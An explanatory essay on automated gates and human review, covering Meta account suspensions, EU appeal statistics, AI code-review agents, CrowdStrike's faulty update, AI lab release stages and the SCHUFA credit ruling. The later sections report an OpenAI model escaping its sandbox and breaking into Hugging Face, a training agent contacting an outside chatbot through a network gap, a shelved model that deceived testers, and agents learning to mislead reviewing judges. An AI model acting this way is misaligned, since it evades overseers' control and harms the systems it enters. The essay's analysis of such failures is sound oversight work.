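On October 17, 2026, the protest coalition No Kings held events across the United States to encourage early voting. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account. The account came back after about 90 minutes, but organisers could not post until after 5 p.m., according to *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026). Shortly after 6 p.m., a Meta spokesperson called the suspension an error.

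The suspension lasted ninety minutes, but the coalition had built up that audience partly so it could reach people on days like this one, and the main part of the day was over by the time it could post again. In the earlier formula for late review, u is the share of errors that someone corrects before they do damage. Here u was close to zero, although Meta reversed the decision the same afternoon. The case would still look like a success in a report on how long wrongful suspensions last.

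Meta first said that the account had set off automated systems by posting, sharing or commenting unusually often. The next day it said that its network security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles and posts. Whether or not the first explanation was right, a gate that limits activity is most likely to stop organisers on the day of an event, when they post most and a suspension does them the most harm. An average error rate hides this because it counts a wrongful suspension on a quiet day the same as one during a national protest.

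Ten days later, a week before the election, Instagram suspended a page that the Senate candidate Angie Nixon used to reach Latino voters in Florida. Her campaign was posting from a rally at the time. *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the notice gave Nixon until April 25, 2027, to appeal. Those 180 days are a generous limit on how long the user may take, but the campaign's concern was how long Meta would take. The page was back early the next morning, after the rally.

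### A two-hour rule in Brazil

The campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, took Meta to the country's electoral court on October 10. It accused the company of restricting his posts and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Its examples included comments calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner ("presidiário"), which Meta's automatic translation had turned into "president". On October 15 the court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or face a daily fine of 500,000 reais, about $98,000.

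Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. Wallace reports that it gave the court a list of 17 measures, including a promise that a person would review, within two hours, any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' ad accounts.

This rule escalates cases to a person based on who is affected and when, regardless of the model's confidence. That makes sense if a wrongful block becomes much more harmful for a few accounts over a few weeks. With only two campaigns to cover, Meta needed very few reviewers to keep the promise.

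The rule still lets the restriction take effect first. This is level 7 on the 1978 scale of automation, where the computer acts and then informs a person. A two-hour limit would have allowed the whole 90-minute No Kings suspension. For accounts like these, a company could instead have a person review the case before restricting the account, unless waiting would leave a threat or fraud in place. The promise also covered only advertising accounts, so it would not have applied to Lula's ordinary posts, Nixon's page or a protest group.

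A reviewer who handles one restriction at a time also cannot tell whether a company treats two candidates differently. Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate, which they saw as a reason to doubt Meta's technical explanation. Testing that claim requires counting each campaign's wrongful restrictions relative to how much it posted. Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said Meta had treated it unfairly too. Lula won the runoff on October 25 with 51.8% of the valid votes, and by early November the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

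### The missing step before a permanent ban

In June 2026 the Oversight Board issued its first decision on the closure of an account rather than the removal of a post. Meta had permanently closed an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers in 2025. Two of the account's posts showed a journalist's face with a bullseye over it, and a third made a sexual insult against her. The Board agreed that the ban was right but criticised almost everything else about how Meta handled the case.

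Meta did not remove the threats until the journalist complained to people she knew at the company. Staff passed on her complaints twice. The first time, Meta removed the insult and gave the account a strike. It found the threats and closed the account only on the second review. The Board noted that a target without contacts at Meta would have had no recourse.

The other failure concerned the penalties. Meta had restricted the account ten times before the ban, seven of them for 30 days. Each restriction only stopped the user from broadcasting live, although the threats were in ordinary posts. Only users with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live. Meta suspends repeat offenders on Facebook for increasing periods, but it has no temporary suspension for breaking the rules on Instagram, so the next penalty after losing live video is a permanent ban. For egregious violations, Meta's policy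 offers nothing between letting strikes accumulate and a permanent ban. The Board suggested making accounts read-only for a set time, and using longer temporary suspensions where there are mitigating circumstances.

Some invented costs show why this step matters so much when the judgment is uncertain. Suppose that leaving an abusive account open costs 100, and permanently banning an innocent user also costs 100. A month's suspension costs an innocent user 10 and prevents most of the harm from an abusive one, leaving 20. If p is the probability that the account is abusive, the expected costs are:

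leave open: 100 × p

suspend: 10 × (1 − p) + 20 × p

ban: 100 × (1 − p)

If the company can only ban an account or leave it alone, it should ban every account for which p, the probability that the user is guilty, is above 0.5. If it can also suspend accounts, it should suspend those with p between about 0.11 and 0.82 and ban only those above that range. At a probability of 0.6, a ban has an expected loss of 40, compared with 16 for a suspension. Forty in every hundred accounts at that probability belong to innocent users, and a company that couldn't suspend accounts would permanently close all forty.

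The Board also said that users should learn what role automation played, be able to give written reasons for an appeal, and keep access to the explanation and the appeal form after losing their account. It said companies should prioritize human review in borderline cases. These principles do not bind Meta, because the Board treated the case as a pilot and made no formal recommendations. The Board also cannot take appeals from users who have lost their accounts.

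More than 750 people sent the Board comments that met its terms, and many described automated decisions with no human involvement, even on appeal. Most people who write in have a grievance, so the comments can't be used to estimate how common these failures are. But even rare errors matter at Meta's scale. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Board member Michael McConnell says Meta disables billions of accounts every year, many of them for good reason. If only one closure in 10,000 were wrong, there would be 100,000 wrongful bans for every billion accounts disabled.

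### A legal right to more than an automatic answer

The EU's Digital Services Act allows platforms to moderate content automatically but not to leave appeals entirely to a model. Platforms must give users a reason for each removal or restriction, as the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains. They must also run an internal complaints system, and Article 20 of the Act requires them to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, not solely by automated means.

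How much this protects users depends on what supervision means in practice. An employee who confirms a model's recommendations at a glance may satisfy the wording, but the model then effectively decides the appeal too. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission has preliminarily found that the ways Meta lets users challenge moderation decisions do not comply with the Act. Meta can contest that finding before the Commission makes a final decision.

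European figures suggest that platforms get few enough appeals for people to read them all. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts 165 million appeals to platforms over about two years. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 6.9 million hours a year, or the work of roughly 3,900 full-time staff across all the platforms. TikTok alone has 3,738 moderators covering the EU, according to Drecksler (2026), after cutting their number by about 41% since October 2024. Hard cases would take longer than five minutes, and more people would appeal if they expected a person to read what they wrote, but having people read every appeal would still be feasible, unlike having them read every decision.

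### Why a 30% reversal rate is not an error rate

Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that people appealed, or almost 50 million. The people who appeal are not a random sample, so the share of all moderation decisions that are wrong may not be 30%.

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts and users appeal 500 of the removals. Of the 500 posts, 200 were wrongly removed, and the platform restores 150 of those. Its reversal rate is 30% whether it wrongly removed 500 posts in all, an error rate of 5%, or 2,000, an error rate of 20%. Users never appealed 300 of the wrongful removals in the first case and 1,800 in the second.

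*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers 630 million records of moderation decisions that eight platforms sent to the EU's public database for the second half of 2025. At that pace, two years would produce about 2.5 billion decisions, of which users would have appealed about one in fifteen and platforms would have reversed about 2%. The decision and appeal figures may not cover the same platforms, so the 2% is approximate. As a measure of wrongful decisions, it is closer to a minimum than an estimate, because it leaves out those that nobody appealed and those that platforms wrongly upheld on appeal, though it also includes any correct decisions that platforms reversed by mistake.

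According to DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, experts commissioned by Facebook warned in 2019 against using reversals as the only public measure of accuracy. They asked the company to publish *precision*, the share of its removals that were correct, and *recall*, the share of violating content that it caught. Platforms now have to report both to the EU.

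### TikTok's 97.6%

For the second half of 2025, TikTok reported a precision of 97.6%. Social Media Today quotes its report as saying that this share of automated decisions was "confirmed as correct", and Trujillo and colleagues found the same figure in its official filing. TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in those six months, and its software handled 93.8% without human review, or about 105 million. The errors implied are

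105 million × (1 − 0.976) ≈ 2.5 million,

or nearly 14,000 wrongful removals a day.

The accuracy of the 2.5 million figure depends on how TikTok confirmed that a decision was correct. In an earlier report, TikTok (2023) judged its automated removals by the outcomes of user appeals, which means a removal that nobody appeals counts as correct. If TikTok still used this method in 2025, the figure includes only the errors that users contested successfully, and the real total is higher. If it had people check a random sample instead, the figure could be about right.

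TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last three months of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That reinstatement rate of 4.8% is twice the error rate implied by the European precision figure, which is some reason to treat the European figure with caution. The comparison is loose, because the worldwide total includes removals by people and counts only videos.

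TikTok's filing gives a recall of 0.938, which matches the 93.8% of violating content that its software removed without human review. If these are the same statistic, it counts only violations that TikTok eventually found, so unnoticed abuse does not lower the score. Other platforms seem to define recall differently. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' content, and Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.0000 with a recall of 0.52. Both Facebook figures can be correct because nearly all posts are harmless and leaving them alone counts as accurate, but this makes the accuracy figure nearly useless.

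### Disputes without evidence

EU users who lose an appeal to the platform can go to an independent dispute body. Appeals Centre Europe, which covers six platforms, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. How far it got depended on the kind of dispute:

| Kind of dispute | Decisions made | Examined with the content | Platform's decision overturned, where examined |
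|---|---|---|---|
| Platform left content up | More than 3,200 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed content | Nearly 1,800 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | About 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

When a platform leaves a post up, the Centre can often follow a link to see it, but after a suspension only the platform has the evidence. To judge a suspension, the Centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. In the vast majority of cases, the platforms did not send it. Some said they could not find the post, although users had supplied the details that the platforms had agreed were enough to identify it. Others sent something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile. Some argued that bans for repeated violations fall outside this part of the Act, which the Centre disputes.

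If the Centre receives no content within 30 days, it may decide for the user by default. It made 7,378 default decisions in the year, but its decisions do not bind platforms, and it often doesn't learn whether they complied. Counting the defaults as reversals would raise the overturn rate from 59%, the rate for cases the Centre examined, to 88%. The 35% overturn rate for suspensions is also uncertain, because it is based on the few files that platforms chose to provide. It is too low if platforms were more willing to send files that supported their decisions.

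The Centre cannot take disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. Rodney's case involved both, so the Centre could not have taken it even if she had lived in the EU. Decisions took 65 days on average, which is too slow for an election or for a business that depends on Instagram for its income.

A platform could remove the main obstacle to appeals by saving the offending post and the reason for the ban whenever it closes an account, and keeping both until every appeal deadline has passed. Without these records, the platform may be unable to show that a ban was justified, even when it was.

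### Missed abuse and wrongful bans

So far most of the errors have been false blocks. The platforms' own figures suggest that false allows are more common. Precision and recall together give the number of mistakes of each kind for every 100 correct removals:

| | Wrongly removed | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 4 | 92 |
| Instagram | 3 | 37 |
| TikTok | 2.5 | 7 |

On Facebook, the software missed about 22 violations for each item it wrongly removed, though people may have caught some of the missed violations later. TikTok's low figure probably reflects its definition of recall. Disputes brought to the Appeals Centre also suggest that platforms leave up content that breaks their rules. When platforms had left up reported content, the Centre disagreed with them in 70% of hate speech cases and 75% of cases about violence and crime, although people presumably bring it the clearest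 cases.

The number of errors alone is not enough to decide which kind a company should work harder to avoid. Many missed violations are insults that few people see, and many wrongful removals affect a single photo. Severe cases of either error are rare. The violations missed in the journalist's case included death threats in front of 70,000 followers, and the Oversight Board cites a survey in which over 40% of women journalists had suffered offline harm linked to attacks that began online. The Hansons stood to lose their business. A company that raises its threshold will mistakenly close fewer businesses like theirs but leave more threats up.

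A platform can avoid much of this trade-off by handling urgent actions differently from permanent ones. Software can hide a suspected threat at once, with a low threshold, because hiding threats is urgent and a post hidden by mistake is easy to restore. The decision to delete an account and its data can be left to a person, since deletion is permanent and rarely urgent once the account can no longer post.

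Large platforms close too many accounts for people to check every closure. TikTok removed 147.7 million fake accounts worldwide in the last three months of 2025. But few owners of fake accounts will write an explanation and wait for an answer, and the accounts that matter most to people usually have years of posts and real followers. A platform could require a person to review any account with such a history, or any account whose owner has appealed, before deleting it. Until that review, the platform could keep the account in the read-only mode the Board proposed. This would have silenced the man who threatened the journalist as quickly as a ban, and it would have stopped the hackers in Rodney's accounts while she proved the accounts were hers.

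## Automated checks before code and AI models are released

Putting a suspicious account in read-only mode limits the harm while someone decides whether to delete it. Software companies similarly protect themselves by releasing new code to a few users first. AI models now carry out some of the checks that come before that release.

### From proposed change to release

A change to software usually goes through these steps:

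1. A programmer or a coding agent submits a pull request.
2. Automated tests run the changed code and compare the results with the expected ones.
3. A reviewer reads the change and may ask for corrections.
4. Someone merges the change into the main version of the software.
5. The company releases the new version to a small share of users, then to larger shares.
6. Everyone gets it.

A project can give a reviewing model more or less power over the merge:

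| The model's verdict is | If the model approves | If the model objects |
|---|---|---|
| A comment | A person decides | A person decides |
| A required check, alongside a person's approval | A person decides | The merge stops until someone changes the code or overrides the check |
| The trigger for an automatic merge | The change is merged | The change goes back to its writer or to a person |

A required check can cause a false block on its own, but a false allow happens only if a person also makes a mistake. If that person approves everything the model passes, the second row works like the third.

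Version control makes a bad merge fairly easy to reverse until the change reaches users. Some companies release every merged change automatically, so their merge gate is also their release gate.

### What studies of code review have measured

Agents write code faster than people can read it. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) cite 75% as the share of new code at Google that AI generates. They studied 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects across three periods. In the first period, the projects had no generative AI reviewers. In the second, they had language models that commented on changes, and in the third, agents that could also search the project and run tools.

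Projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually took 8.5 days per thousand lines of code in the first period and 2.5 days less in the third. Projects that adopted agents rapidly started at 10.4 days and dropped by 4.5 days. Projects that used language models on nearly every pull request in the second period saw no significant change. Projects chose their own tools, and much else changed over those years, so AI may not account for all of the reduction.

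Most of the faster reviews still involved a person, though that person often did little. Where an agent went first or several agents took part, agents did the inspection in 75% to 95% of cases, and a person then added one short comment. In one case, the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the change. In a review like that, the agent's output is close to a de facto gate.

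Zhong and colleagues found no matching gain in quality, but their measure provides little information about bugs. They counted "review smells", signs of a poor process such as a missing description or a decision that takes more than two days. In the second and third periods, 69% to 76% of pull requests with human-only review had at least one smell, compared with 78% to 94% for most kinds of review involving AI. The gap came mainly from one smell, which appears when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. A project that uses one AI reviewer for every change will show that smell regardless of how many bugs the reviewer catches.

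According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), projects adopted 16.6% of suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. The 16.6% isn't an accuracy rate, since some of the suggestions that weren't adopted were presumably right. Programmers can dismiss an unhelpful comment in a few seconds, but if a project made the same agent a required check, the agent could hold up changes over the kinds of suggestions that programmers now mostly dismiss.

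Past human decisions are also a poor standard for testing a model. In *What 153K Agentic Pull Requests Reveal About Merge, Rejection, and Conflict*, Peralta and colleagues examined 717 pull requests by coding agents in detail. Only 35.7% of the rejections reflected a real failure by the agent. Another 31.2% had causes such as duplicated work or project policy, and 33.1% had no visible reason. A model scored against those decisions would be penalized for approving sound code. None of these three studies counted the bugs that each kind of reviewer let through, which is the figure needed to evaluate a merge gate.

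### Why two checks with 10% misses need not give 1%

A project might hope to make up for an imperfect reviewer by adding a second. If two checks each miss 10% of faults, and their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If the misses are correlated, the share is higher. With a miss rate of m for each check and a correlation of ρ between their misses, the share of faults that both miss is

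m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both checks miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.21 | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

The second row uses a measured value. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. They estimate that the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula is n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ], where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ρ at 0.21, the result never rises above 4.8, however many judges vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a worse case, in which the best judge alone did better than the panel. These correlations cover judging in general. The correlation for dangerous bugs could be higher or lower, and a company would have to measure it.

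The two models can make the same mistakes even if they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a link between the models.

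The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it can't go into the formula above, but it does explain how a model ends up approving bad work. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, and a judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones, whose right answers they marked wrong when they were mistaken themselves. A company that upgrades the model writing its code but keeps the old reviewer can expect more false blocks.

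A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with specialised grading models and found that the two shared most of their confident errors. One possible cause is shared training data. Another is disagreement among the human graders who wrote the answer key, in which case some of the "errors" may have been reasonable verdicts.

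Running tests can catch mistakes that a model misses when it only reads the code. Tests are much less useful if the agent that wrote the code also wrote them, because an agent that misunderstood the request will test for the wrong behaviour.

### When the reviewer becomes a target

A reviewing model's miss rate also depends on how the workflow uses its approvals. *What 153K Agentic Pull Requests Reveal About Merge, Rejection, and Conflict* recommends sending the reviewer's objections back to the coding agent, which revises its change and resubmits it. This fixes many real bugs, but it also gives a bad change several chances to pass.

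Suppose only 1% of an agent's attempts at a task are correct, and the reviewer approves 95% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. If the agent can try only once, it gets a wrong change merged 9.9% of the time. If it can try up to 20 times, stopping at the first approval, it gets a change merged 90% of the time, and 91% of those merges are wrong. The extra attempts raise the chance of a wrong merge from about 10% to 82%, even though the reviewer's accuracy hasn't changed.

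This calculation treats each attempt as an independent chance for the reviewer to err. A reviewer that recognises the same mistake each time would do better, but the agent also reads the objections and can change whatever drew them, with or without fixing the fault. Training has a stronger effect, because a model rewarded for passing a particular judge will learn whatever gets its work approved, including ways to mislead the judge. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

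Limiting the number of attempts helps. Claude Code and Codex do this for single commands by capping denials. A company can also reserve a second judge and a set of tests that it doesn't use for training or for choosing between attempts. If the second judge passes far fewer changes than the first, the agent has probably been exploiting the first one's weaknesses. The correlated errors described above limit this method too, since a change that fools one judge may fool both.

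### How a faulty file passed CrowdStrike's checks

An automated check can share a mistake with the work it is checking even if the check doesn't use AI. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. The organisations affected included airlines, hospitals and banks.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. The company released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Small files describing new attack patterns skipped these stages so that customers could respond to threats quickly. A program called the Content Validator checked each file before release.

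CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a change that February. The company had defined a new type of pattern with 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Three checks failed to reveal the mismatch:

- The validator compared files with the written definition, which contained the same wrong number.
- All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never looked for the missing value.
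- Four earlier files of this type had worked, but they had wildcards there as well.

One of the new files in July had a real pattern in the 21st field. Falcon tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike says it had released the file partly because of "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator" and the success of earlier releases. The four earlier releases were no evidence about this fault, because none of them had a real pattern in that field. Even if each could have triggered the fault, four clean releases would be compatible with a failure rate of just over 50%.

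CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it, but most of the damage came after that. Many computers that already had the file could not start up to collect a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. About 99% were running again by July 29, ten days after the file's release.

### What a staged rollout can catch

In a *canary release*, a company gives a new version to a small group and watches for problems before releasing it more widely. If something goes wrong, the company *rolls back* by returning that group to the old version. A canary release can reveal mistakes that the writer, the reviewer and the validator all share, because its result depends on what the software does on real machines.

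Suppose a company has to update a million customer computers. It could update them all at once, or it could update 1,000, then 10,000, then 100,000, then the rest, stopping at the first crash. If a fault crashes a share p of computers, the chance that none of n updated computers crashes is (1 − p)^n, as with clean audit samples. The table shows the average number of computers that crash.

| The fault crashes | All at once | In four stages |
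|---|---|---|
| Every computer | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | About 4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | About 4 |

Staging cuts the damage from the first fault a thousandfold and from the last by a little more than half. The rarest fault has about a one in three chance of reaching the fourth stage unnoticed, and most of the computers are in that stage. The example assumes that each group is typical of the rest, that crashes appear before the next stage begins, and that computers never crash for other reasons. Real operators have to tell a few extra crashes from the usual number. Canaries also miss slow harm. A program that quietly corrupts one record a day can pass every stage, and rolling it back won't repair the records.

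Each stage takes time, which matters for a file meant to stop a new attack. But the CrowdStrike fault appeared the next time Windows sent Falcon the relevant kind of notice, so even a short trial on a few thousand machines would probably have exposed it. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files, with a waiting period at each stage, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. It also added a check that stops Falcon from reading a missing value, which protects customers even when a bad file is released.

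### Release reviews at AI laboratories

AI companies also release models in stages, but a model can do damage before the first customer has used it. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model escaped its isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened its requirements, which it described that November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), sets out the stages:

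| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, on systems cut off from the internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff, in their ordinary work | The model's own training to behave as intended, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitoring |
| External release | Customers and the public | The same training and classifiers, with investigations afterwards |

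A model has to pass a safety review, which covers both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage. The move to internal use matters because the model gains access to the internet, staff messages and OpenAI's source code.

People make the decisions at these gates. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The executives who decide are also responsible for the company's revenue, which gives them a reason to favour release.

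Some of the emergency stops are automatic. On September 20 an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job, 日本時事新聞 reports. Now the system halts a job automatically when it detects contact with the internet. Researchers can restart a job after a false alarm and lose only some computing time, whereas waiting for a person to stop it could do far more harm.

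OpenAI's release gate has stopped at least one model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers in tests and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned the launch for October, so the decision had a commercial cost. This one case can't show how many unsafe models the gate would let through. A laboratory can also retrain a rejected model and test it again, and if it does this often enough with the same tests, it ends up optimizing the model to pass them rather than to be safe.

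Outside reviewers may notice what a company's own staff overlook. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that OpenAI began in November, in which four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models and safeguards on site. OpenAI also wants each major training run to have a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

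### Meta's reviews of new features

Meta has automated more of its release decisions, though for ordinary products. In May 2025 NPR reported that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of new features' risks to privacy and society. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a feature before it could launch. Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, but internal documents that NPR saw showed it was considering automating reviews in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. That October, Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation as automation replaced manual reviews.

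Automation makes sense for a feature that the company can withdraw the next day, but the team that wants to launch the feature also supplies the evidence. The team can mislead the system without lying if it doesn't recognise a privacy risk that a specialist would ask about. Anthropic avoided a similar problem in auto mode by hiding the coding agent's explanations from the classifier. Meta needs its teams' answers, but specialists could compare a random sample of them with the finished features. Checking only whether each decision followed from the answers would miss risks that the teams had left out.

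### Releasing a model that nobody can recall

When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can limit who uses it and switch it off. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with each customer approved individually. A staged release works much like a canary release. The company can stop the first customers from using the model further, though it can't undo what they have already done with it.

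A company can't withdraw a model after publishing its *weights*, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware, copy it and retrain it to ignore its safeguards. A canary release, which goes to a small group of users first, is impossible because any recipient can pass the file to everyone else. If someone finds a dangerous ability a month later, the company can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it. Anyone who steals the weights can do the same things with them, so the company's release gate works only if its security prevents theft.

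A company can learn a lot by hosting a model for some months before it publishes the weights. Arrow and Fisher's argument for delay applies strongly here, since a company that waits can still publish later. But customers use a hosted model with its safeguards on, so to find out what others could do with the weights, testers have to retrain a copy to remove the safeguards and test that version.

Publication also has benefits. Outside researchers can study the model closely, users can keep their data on their own machines, and no company can cut off their access. The added risk depends on what is already public. If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one prevents little harm, but that argument doesn't apply to the first company to publish at a new level of capability.

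## Automated approvals of credit, benefits, medical care and job applicants

When a bank refuses a loan because of a low credit score, the bank can blame the score, and the company that calculated it can say the bank made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA ruling, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily enough.

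SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned down an applicant, OQ, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her, and she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. It told her the score and outlined the method, but kept the factors and their weights secret as business information. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

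### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone. The Court worked through its three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The Court read this word broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. All sides accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
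3. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them to a similar degree. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could not get the explanation they have a right to. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scores, and the bank could not explain them because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates them.

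OQ's score was in effect a gate, and the ruling applies Article 22 to the company that produced the score. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the result depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score could count as a decision at a bank that always follows it but as advice at a bank that often doesn't. The Court didn't set a percentage of scores that a bank must follow for them to count as decisions, and a rejected applicant can't see how often a bank overrides its scores.

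German courts then disagreed about what applicants had to prove. A court in Bayreuth presumed that a business relied on a score if it had paid for it (*Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). Two months later, the appeal court in Nuremberg held that a mere possibility of influence was not enough (*Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar*, 2025).

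Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on October 21, 2026 that courts should presume a SCHUFA score caused a lender's refusal if the refusal came soon after SCHUFA sent the score, as Hubrig (2026) explains in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*. SCHUFA formally won all four appeals, and the cases went back to a court in Dresden. But the judges rejected its general claim of trade secrecy, according to Rijo (2026) in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*. Where a score decided the outcome, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings.

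Hubrig objects that people get this explanation only after they have lost the loan or the flat. This is a weakness where the loss is permanent, since a landlord won't evict the new tenant. But people can check some things in advance. The four claimants had already received letters listing the data SCHUFA held on them, their recent scores and a risk rating for each type of data, so they could have spotted a wrong entry even without knowing its weight.

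In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* on how companies must explain automated decisions. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (Recent Developments in European Consumer Law, 2025) recounts that a mobile phone company refused CK a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, although her credit score was good. The Court held that the explanation has to describe how the company actually used her data, in terms the person can understand, and that handing over a formula is not enough.

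Regulators have also begun to act on the SCHUFA ruling. In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring a complainant without their consent for use in automated decisions, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated Credit Scoring Under Scrutiny in Europe*. Germany's new rules on scoring took effect on November 20, 2026.

### What European law requires of the human

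Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions of this kind unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene. A lender that qualifies for an exception, for example, may therefore fully automate its decisions and involve a human only afterwards, if the applicant asks.

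A company can also try to avoid Article 22 by putting an employee between the model and the decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) defines an automated decision as one without *meaningful* human involvement, so an employee's signature alone is not enough. European data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. Uber was fined €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts without human review, according to *Uber's €825 Million GDPR Fine* (Duman, 2026).

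Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses the problem through design requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include most of those that assess creditworthiness, decide eligibility for public benefits or screen job applicants. Their makers must build them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, override an output, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias. However, the experiments on reviewers showed that awareness of this bias is a weak protection against it.

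These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026 and delayed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start date for systems of this kind as December 2, 2027.

| | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14 |
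|---|---|---|
| Applies from | May 2018 | December 2, 2027 |
| Main duty falls on | Whoever makes the automated decision | Whoever builds the system |
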